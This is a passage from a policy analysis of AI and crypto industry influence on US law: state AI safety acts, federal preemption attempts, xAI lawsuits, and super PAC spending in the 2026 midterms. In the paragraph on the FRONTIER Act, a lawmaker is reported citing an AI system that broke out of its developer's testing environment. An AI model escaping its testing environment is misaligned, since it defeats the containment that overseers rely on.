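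| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The changes to the bill look more like a concession to the companies than an attempt to fix bad drafting. Hochul was right that nobody can say precisely which risks are "unreasonable", but courts apply standards of reasonableness all the time, and she could have asked for a definition. Instead, the ban was dropped and the fines were cut by 90%. Matching California did, however, also address the companies' complaint about conflicting state rules.

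The companies didn't get everything they wanted in New York. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the deadline for reporting incidents stayed much shorter than California's. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, and those rules could eventually matter more than anything the lobbyists removed. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

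### The moratorium and the defense bill

Congress first tried to stop state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. A clause in the House version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, without putting a federal rule in place. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted yes, said afterward that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

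Republican leaders chose the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Because such bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget, Senator Ted Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband grants. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. But Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, favored a federal pause.

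Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where state law protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and abandoned it a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

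Supporters of preemption tried again that fall through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, argued that state laws would "slow us in the race against China" (BusinessGhana, *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). State officials from both parties objected once more. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill in December.

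The defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, as any later attempt outside the budget process would. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, noted that a revived moratorium would probably need 60 votes. Republicans also could not rely on all of their own senators. In *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, Whittaker called preemption the party's biggest internal divide on technology.

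### The order of December 11, 2025

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws a few days after the defense bill attempt failed. It overrode nothing by itself, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. It directed federal agencies to use other means against the states:

1. The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
2. The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
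3. States with such laws would lose access to part of the money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, and possibly to other grants.
4. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
5. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models.
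6. White House advisers would draft a law for Congress to pass.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The memo lists three possible grounds for a lawsuit. The first is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. This became harder to prove in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork rule that mostly affected farmers in other states. The second is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, but hardly any federal regulations on AI exist. The third is that the law is illegal for some other reason.

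The threat to broadband money also had a weak legal basis. It applied to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for new networks. Lawfare, a legal publication, traces the claimed authority to provisions on approving states' plans and on how states may use the grants. Those provisions do not mention AI laws, and courts generally expect Congress to state grant conditions clearly.

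Agencies carried out the order slowly. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the Commerce list, the broadband condition and the FTC statement were all more than a month overdue. Meanwhile, White House officials were calling legislators in Republican states to get them to change bills the officials disliked. These calls may have had more effect than the order's legal tools, because a provision that legislators drop never becomes law, so no one can defend it in court.

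In a draft statement published that summer, the FTC argued that federal law could implicitly override a state law like Colorado's, which tried to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. By then Colorado had abandoned the original version of that law, according to Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The statement is also only guidance, so neither judges nor a later commission would have to follow it.

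### Two lawsuits by xAI

The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado earlier that month. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department objected that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. No judge ruled on that argument at the time. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until the state finished its regulations, and that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided the request.

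xAI did worse in Minnesota. The state had banned "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban restricted too much lawful speech. The Justice Department supported the company in August, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after its passage to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed. The ruling therefore says little about whether such bans violate the First Amendment.

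The department's choice of this case is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurances. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the administration had said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, and a ban on fake nude images is clearly such a law. Both cases also involved a company owned by the largest donor to Trump's 2024 election effort. That is a reason for suspicion but not strong evidence of a favor, because xAI had already sued and the department could only join existing cases. Neither case concerned SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

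### The bills of 2026

On March 20 the White House released the legislative framework its order had called for, a four-page list of priorities that left the drafting to Congress. Every serious proposal since then would override state AI laws in exchange for some federal regulation.

| Attempt | What it would override | For how long | New federal duties | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most state laws aimed at AI | Ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
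| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | State laws on developing AI models | Three years | Public risk plans, outside audits, fines of up to $1 million a day | Sponsors introduced a revised bill in July |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Not yet public | A duty of care, and government power to block some models | Still under negotiation in mid-September |

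Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models but not on how people use them. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. The draft would have overridden California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data without replacing it. Like SB 53, the draft applied mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it brought back the audits that California had dropped.

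Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the draft almost immediately, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". The draft limited preemption to three years, but that is a long time in AI, and companies could have lobbied to extend the limit before it expired.

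The sponsors returned in July with the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. A policy director at AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also thought the bill was an improvement, but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report violations.

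The Senate draft goes furthest in regulating developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under the draft, developers of the most capable models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The federal government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. California and New York have reporting rules but no power to block a model. A company that wanted to escape those rules could end up needing the federal government's tacit permission to release its products.

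House plans from November would reportedly take another approach and leave stronger state laws in force. Such a federal minimum takes little away from the states, so it hardly needs an expiration date. It would also give the companies much less of what they asked for, because California could still go further. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects that the midterms will leave the patchwork in place but could produce a federal standard.

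Congress has thus asked more of the companies with each major attempt, partly because a bill that needs 60 votes must offer Democrats something. The safety failures of 2026 also made it much harder to argue that no rules were necessary.

### One national rule or many

The best argument for a national rule is that the dangers are national. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens every state, and the knowledge needed to test for that ability is mostly in federal agencies, some of it classified. California's emergency office can collect incident reports but can't do this testing. Another argument is that California's laws affect the models Texans use, though Texans have no say in electing California's legislators. Adam Thierer makes a version of this case in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, and several Democrats have joined Republicans in sponsoring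 a single standard.

The industry usually argues that small companies can't cope with 50 sets of rules. That argument is weaker against frontier safety laws, because startups with little revenue are exempt from most of California's SB 53, and New York copied much of that law's text. The argument is stronger against the many state laws on AI in hiring, health care or customer service, which often apply to ordinary businesses.

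The best argument for state AI laws is that they already exist, while Congress has debated AI safety since 2023 without passing a law on it. State laws also do not depend on who is president, whereas a new president can revoke a federal rule made by executive order on inauguration day, as happened to President Biden's reporting requirement. And they give Congress something to copy, as the June draft did by borrowing heavily from California. The Center for American Progress accepts that preemption can sometimes be appropriate but prefers the model of the Clean Air Act, which sets a national minimum and lets states adopt stronger protections.

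A ten-year moratorium would have blocked good state laws as well as bad ones, so the defects of particular laws do little to justify it. State lawmakers can write bad laws, and Colorado's retreat suggests that its legislators came to doubt their own, but they can also repair a bad law quickly.

### Who asked for preemption

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Ten-year moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead | Favored federal preemption |
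| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after the signing | Reportedly lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticized it | Supported |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then leaned toward support | Endorsed | Opposed |
| Governors | Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it | 17 Republicans opposed it, while Polis favored a pause |

Anthropic also wanted a federal standard, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt" because it offered no federal rule in return. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, but still called for a national law. By then the bill's toughest provisions were being removed, so the companies gave up little by supporting it.

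The Republican Party's earlier positions explain this campaign less well than they explain the repeal of Biden's order. The party's 2024 platform did not mention state AI laws, and many Republicans have long defended state authority against Washington. The moratorium appeared in a House bill two months after OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked the White House for preemption. Thierer had already proposed a moratorium in 2024, but the companies probably helped make it a priority for an administration whose voters had not asked for it.

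The companies had enough influence to get preemption into a House bill and an executive order, but by early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any state AI law. They did better with two Democratic governors, Newsom and Hochul, who each stopped a stricter bill and later signed a milder one, which is now law.

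## Crypto and AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, a group of AI investors and executives launched a super PAC to help elect a friendlier Congress. They copied Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that had taken credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Under this model, a super PAC collects a large sum from a few donors, helps allies in both parties, punishes a few prominent critics, and says little about the industry in its ads.

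The midterms of November 3, 2026, tested that model for both industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts their combined spending at $250 million and finds that most of the money in close races backed losing candidates.

### Two AI networks

The first AI group, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rule that overrides state AI laws. Its rival, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. It would let federal law override state laws only once the federal rules are strong enough on their own, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The two groups disagree less than their fights suggest, since both accept some federal regulation and want to protect children online. Both also depend on people or companies with a financial stake in AI.

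Leading the Future's money came from very few people. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts for 2025. Half came from Andreessen Horowitz, credited equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Nearly all the rest came from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna. OpenAI itself is not listed as a donor. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each.

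The group itself announced higher totals. It launched with a reported $100 million and said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The launch figure probably included pledges, since the main committee had received only half that amount by the end of 2025.

Public First's money is harder to trace. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic has stipulated that the nonprofit may not spend the gift on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First another $1 million.

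Outsiders can't easily check whether the condition made a difference. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's arm for Democratic races, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. About 94% of it came from other Public First organizations, according to filings collected in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so the filings don't show who originally gave most of this money. Even if the nonprofit kept Anthropic's gift separate, the gift could pay for its other work and leave more of its other donors' money for elections.

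Leading the Future also has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, which makes it easier to tell each party's voters what they want to hear. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported, AI and crypto groups promised Democratic voters that the candidates the groups backed would fight the Trump administration.

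Leading the Future names its donors but may be hiding whom it pays. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission in May 2026 and explains it in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Think Big, an affiliate of Leading the Future, had paid over $6.4 million, or 96.8% of its total spending, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission, another affiliate, had paid over $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its total, to a different new company. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

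Federal law requires a super PAC to name the firms that actually make and place its ads, and the center argues these companies exist only on paper. It suggests the real vendors may have wanted to avoid public anger over AI, or pressure from politicians who expect them to work for only one party. The complaint is only an allegation. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed five weeks later, still lists Lantern as the company it paid.

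### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins in November. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

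News reports give the same total for the AI groups' spending against Bores but different totals for their spending in support of him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest total. The totals differ mainly because the reports count different committees.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Whose spending it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sledge | About $8.2 million | About $13.1 million | The two main networks, $21.3 million in all |
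| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | All AI super PACs in the race |

The AI spending against Bores came from Think Big and totaled $8.16 million, according to filings collected in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Sledge gives only a combined total for the two networks, so Public First's share in the table is that total minus Think Big's spending.

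Several committees supported Bores. An early count in Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* lists $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, $1.9 million from You Can Push Back and about $580,000 from Dream NYC. A fourth group, Guardrails Alliance, was buying ads in the last week, according to a tracker run by White's newsletter, Citation Needed. Only Jobs and Democracy PAC belongs to Public First. You Can Push Back's money came from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Larsen had pledged $3.5 million to help Bores.

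The extra committees can plausibly account for the $6 million difference between Public First's $13.1 million and Rogelberg's $19 million. They don't explain why Stan's figure for Public First is about $2 million higher than the subtraction gives. The safest summary is that the two networks spent about $21 million and all the AI groups together about $27 million.

By June 9, two weeks before the vote, Think Big had reported spending $6.5 million against Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists only $3.9 million in spending for him by then. Public First therefore spent most of its money in the last two weeks, and by the end Bores's AI supporters had spent more than twice as much as his AI opponents.

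Industry money doesn't fully explain Bores's loss. Lasher was already the favorite and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's defeat also didn't rid Leading the Future of his policies, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Addressing the two AI companies on election night, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you".

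The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and credited the backlash with bringing him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The backlash probably did make Bores better known, but so did $19 million of advertising supporting him, and candidates who start out obscure often gain support during a campaign anyway.

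Both networks were also trying to influence people who weren't on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect attacks if they wrote an AI law without the industry, while Public First wanted them to know they would have help. Bores had warned that the spending would deter others.

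At least one legislator was not deterred. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign and won the same night Bores lost.

### The move to safe seats

By late October, the two main AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge found that just 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan quotes a wider count, which includes other AI super PACs, of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

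Leading the Future had $31 million available in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The super PAC spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

Sledge attributes the retreat largely to public anger about data centers and jobs. The November results support that explanation, since voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But Rogelberg quotes a poll of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues. People can vote against a nearby data center without choosing a senator because of AI. The groups may also have decided that backing candidates in safe seats was a cheaper way to gain allies.

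Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. By Stan's count, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on her primary runoff. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the election.

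Democrats were also winning Republican Senate seats in several other states, including Iowa, Texas and Kansas, so we can't conclude that AI money or AI policy caused Graham's loss. But the nickname suggests Andrews thought a connection with the AI industry would hurt her opponent. Fairshake had not faced that problem in 2024, when crypto was unpopular but few voters were thinking about it.

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary to help Rhett Marques, who then lost in November. In the closest races, most of the Republicans either network had supported lost.

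Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Fairshake's second campaign

Crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had raised, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Fairshake and its two affiliates accounted for $154.5 million. They spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats, and another $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in primaries.

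The largest sum by far went to Ohio, where Sherrod Brown was trying to return to the Senate. The crypto industry spent about $64 million on the race, with $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown. Some reports give a lower figure because they count only Fairshake's network, which had spent more than $55 million by October 21, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026). The network's Republican affiliate spent about $24 million in September alone, according to Tomlin's *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race* (2026).

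In 2024, the crypto industry spent $40 million against Brown, and he lost by about 3.6 points while Donald Trump carried Ohio easily. In 2026, a good year for Democrats, the industry spent over 50% more and Brown won. The comparison is rough because he faced a different opponent, but it suggests that the national mood mattered more than crypto money in both elections. It also makes Fairshake's boast after 2024 that Brown was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts" much less convincing.

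The industry lost a more useful politician in Wisconsin, where it spent $1.9 million. Bryan Steil, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat. In Nebraska, Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent, who lost to Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican on the Banking Committee. That was a success, but the spending was perhaps unnecessary because Osborn had also spoken well of crypto.

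Crypto super PACs did better in the primaries. They spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million, or 64%, backed winners. One winner was Andy Barr of Kentucky, who received nearly $8 million in support and went on to win a Senate seat. Money may matter more in primaries because voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. But crypto groups spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won both the primary and the seat.

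### What the win rates measure

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White divided the races by whether Fairshake's candidate was already the favorite.

| What to count | Result | Rate | What the rate measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All races, by Fairshake's count | 86 of 93 | 92% | How often Fairshake was on the winning side for any reason |
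| Races where its candidate was favored | 74 of 74 | 100% | How well it picked likely winners |
| Competitive races | 10 of 18 | 56% | How it did when either side could win |
| Competitive general elections only | 1 of 4 | 25% | How it did in close races in November |
| Dollars spent | About half of $154.5 million | About 50% | How much of its money backed winners |

White's two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, compared with 86 in 93 in the other count. The extra race can explain at most one of the two extra wins, so the counts must also differ on the result of at least one other race. The difference is too small to matter here.

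Fairshake's overall win rate mostly reflects how many safe races it entered. It won 10 of 18 competitive races, or 56%. Adding 74 certain or likely wins raises the rate to 84 of 92, or 91%. If Fairshake had sent small checks to 200 favorites instead of 74, the rate would have been 210 of 218, or 96%, with the same results in competitive races.

Ten wins in 18 is a more informative figure, but picking sides by coin flip would do at least that well about 41% of the time. It also doesn't measure how many votes the money moved. Ten wins would be impressive if Fairshake's candidates had mostly been behind before the money arrived, and disappointing if they had been slightly ahead. White's *Election results* counts a general election race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one side, so some of these races had a modest favorite.

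Fairshake sided with the Republican in all four close November races, so one national swing toward Democrats could have defeated several of its candidates at once. The result looks worse for Fairshake than it should because the races were not independent tests. The dollar figure has a related weakness, since Ohio alone accounts for most of the money that backed losers.

### What a loss can prove

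A candidate's defeat doesn't show that the money spent supporting them had no effect. Husted might have lost by more without it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how similar races went without the spending. Fairshake and the AI groups chose their races deliberately, so the races they skipped may not be comparable.

The losses do more damage to the groups' ability to frighten lawmakers. A threat to spend millions against legislators works best if they think the spending could end their careers, and White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to think so. Steil's defeat also shows friendly members that the industry can't always protect them. But Brown was a well-known former senator running in a favorable year. A first-term House member might still prefer to avoid even a $2 million attack, which takes time and money to answer even if it fails. The crypto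 groups also have roughly $90 million left.

Legislators' fear of super PACs is hard to observe because a legislator who quietly drops an idea leaves no record of the reason. On AI, the visible evidence points to limited fear, though it would not include legislators who decided to say nothing. In the month after Bores lost, the sponsors of the main House bill introduced their FRONTIER Act, with new duties for developers, and senators were negotiating a stricter draft by September.

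Spending can also make an issue more prominent, whoever wins. Axios credits the AI groups with making AI more visible to voters, and Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to look stronger on AI safety. That attention helps Public First even where its candidates lost, but it is an expensive side effect for Leading the Future. Data center disputes and the year's safety failures probably did at least as much to draw attention to AI.

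The money spent on safe seats may turn out to be the better investment. Sledge points out that an industry can gain as much from a few members who block regulation as from members who pass laws. This suits an industry that wants Congress to do nothing. Leading the Future wants to stop strict federal rules, but it also wants Congress to pass a law overriding the states, which a few allies in safe seats can't do by themselves.

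## What the cases share, and what can be shown about cause

Six mechanisms recur in the seven cases, from Google's ties to the Obama campaign to the super PACs of 2026. In the table, "documented" means that public records or people involved confirm the industry used the mechanism. In the last two columns, it means that officials dropped a case or an order, or that the industry or its allies tried to override state law. It never means the mechanism changed the outcome. "Alleged" marks a claim without good proof, and "absent" means the mechanism played no important part in that case, though the industry may well use it elsewhere.

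| Case | Campaign money | Appointments | Access | Comments and information | Dropped enforcement | Override of state law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2008–2016 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented | Absent |
| Broadband, 2015–2025 | Absent | Documented | Alleged | Documented | Absent | Documented |
| Fintech, 2016–2026 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
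| Crypto, 2023–2026 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent |
| Federal AI safety policy, 2025–2026 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| State AI laws, 2024–2026 | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented |
| Super PACs in the 2026 midterms | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented |

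The one "alleged" entry is Gigi Sohn's complaint that lobbyists had kept her off the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Crypto companies and AI developers used nearly the same mechanisms after the 2024 election. Crypto companies got a federal law they wanted within six months of the inauguration, while AI developers still have no federal override of state AI laws almost two years later. An industry's use of a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that it got what it wanted.

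### Quick gains and lasting gains

The quickest changes needed only one official's decision. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew its guidance on holding crypto three days later. A future president could restore the order, and a future SEC chair could restore the guidance, almost as fast.

Some quick changes are also hard to undo. Congress used the Congressional Review Act (CRA) to repeal the broadband privacy rules, which were gone 73 days after the 2017 inauguration and have never come back. The FCC took until December of that year to repeal net neutrality, and a later FCC reversed the repeal. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase within six weeks of the 2025 inauguration, and no later SEC can bring the same claims. An industry worried about the next election should prefer a CRA repeal or a permanent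 dismissal to friendly guidance, and it can often get either one sooner than a new rule.

Industries had more success removing rules and ending lawsuits than getting new laws passed. Google avoided a search case for almost eight years, the carriers got the repeal they wanted, and the crypto exchanges got the cases against them dismissed. But no company took up the national fintech charter, the Clarity Act stalled in the Senate, and Congress has repeatedly declined to override state AI laws. The GENIUS Act on stablecoins is the main exception. Procedure explains much of this pattern, since one agency can drop a lawsuit but most new laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

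The clearest signs of influence come from three sudden reversals in the second Trump administration. The consumer finance bureau rescued its open banking rule after fintech executives appealed to the White House. Brian Quintenz's nomination was paused after Tyler Winklevoss asked for a pause, and the president postponed an AI order after David Sacks telephoned him. In each case, no election or court ruling came between the old decision and the new one.

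In each case, other companies wanted the opposite result. Banks opposed the open banking rule, Andreessen Horowitz had employed Quintenz, and at least two leading developers favored the AI order. This is probably partly why the public knows about the appeals, since people on the losing side had a motive to talk. When a whole industry agrees, its private requests may stay private because no one who knows about them has a grievance.

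### How AI differs

The earlier fights over net neutrality and customer data were between industries, with Google opposing the broadband carriers and banks opposing fintech firms. AI companies are divided within their own industry. Investors and executives tied to competing developers have funded opposite sides of the same elections, and the developers themselves disagreed about California's safety bills. This makes it harder for any of them to tell Congress what "the industry" needs, but it doesn't mean that any of them represents the public.

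National security agencies also have their own reasons to seek influence over AI. The June 2026 order gave the National Security Agency a role in the government's voluntary tests, and the export ban on Anthropic showed that security concerns can lead to a ban. No agency had a comparable interest in crypto exchanges or broadband carriers. Security agencies are harder for a company to sideline after an election, and they can also hurt a company the president dislikes.

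Public hostility has been a bigger problem for AI companies than it was for crypto companies. Few voters had crypto in mind in 2024, but by 2026 candidates were attacking each other over AI money.

AI's safety failures have also been highly visible, and officials tightened their approach after several of them. Crypto's history suggests that the pressure from such failures may not last. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase only 27 months after the exchange FTX collapsed.

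### What researchers have been able to test

An industry's money harms the public only if it gets officials' attention, that attention changes a decision, and the new decision is worse for the public than the old one. Researchers know a good deal about the first step and much less about the other two.

| Mechanism | Best kind of evidence | Main finding | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
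| Campaign money | Randomized experiment | Donors meet more senior people in Congress | Whether the meetings change votes |
| Access | Sudden loss of a political contact; share prices | Clients and investors value connections | Whether policy changes, and how much |
| Appointments and the revolving door | Statistical comparison of SEC lawyers | Future industry lawyers were mostly as tough as others, or tougher | What agency leaders do, and which cases never start |
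| Comments and information | Statistical comparison of comments and rules | Final rules tend to follow business comments | Whether the comments caused the changes |
| Dropped enforcement | Individual cases | Timing and official reasons | How often industry pressure is the cause |
| Override of state law | Individual cases | Who asked, and when | How often industry pressure is the cause |

The influence of campaign money is hard to measure because donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them, as in Ferguson and colleagues' analysis of crypto money and House Democrats. This can make the money look more influential than it is. But if donors spend the most on doubtful legislators and win some of them over, the money can look ineffective even though it worked.

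Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided both problems by running an experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical, asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, each of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers put similar offices in groups of three and randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email calling the visitors "local campaign donors". The other two offices received an email that called them "local constituents" but was otherwise the same in substance.

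The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to take part in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (about 8 of 64) and 2.4% of the offices that didn't (about 3 of 127). With so few cases, the true size of the difference is quite uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The donors got more important people in their meetings, but they did not get more meetings overall (52% of offices offered one, compared with 57% for constituents).

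This is the best causal evidence on any of the six mechanisms. It probably understates what a large donor can expect, because the email didn't claim that the visitors had given to that particular member and mentioned no amounts. The experiment provides little evidence about votes, though, because only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares from the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

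Donors may have no such advantage where officials have less choice. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how cities in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors got better access. The law requires cities to answer these requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

### The price of a connection

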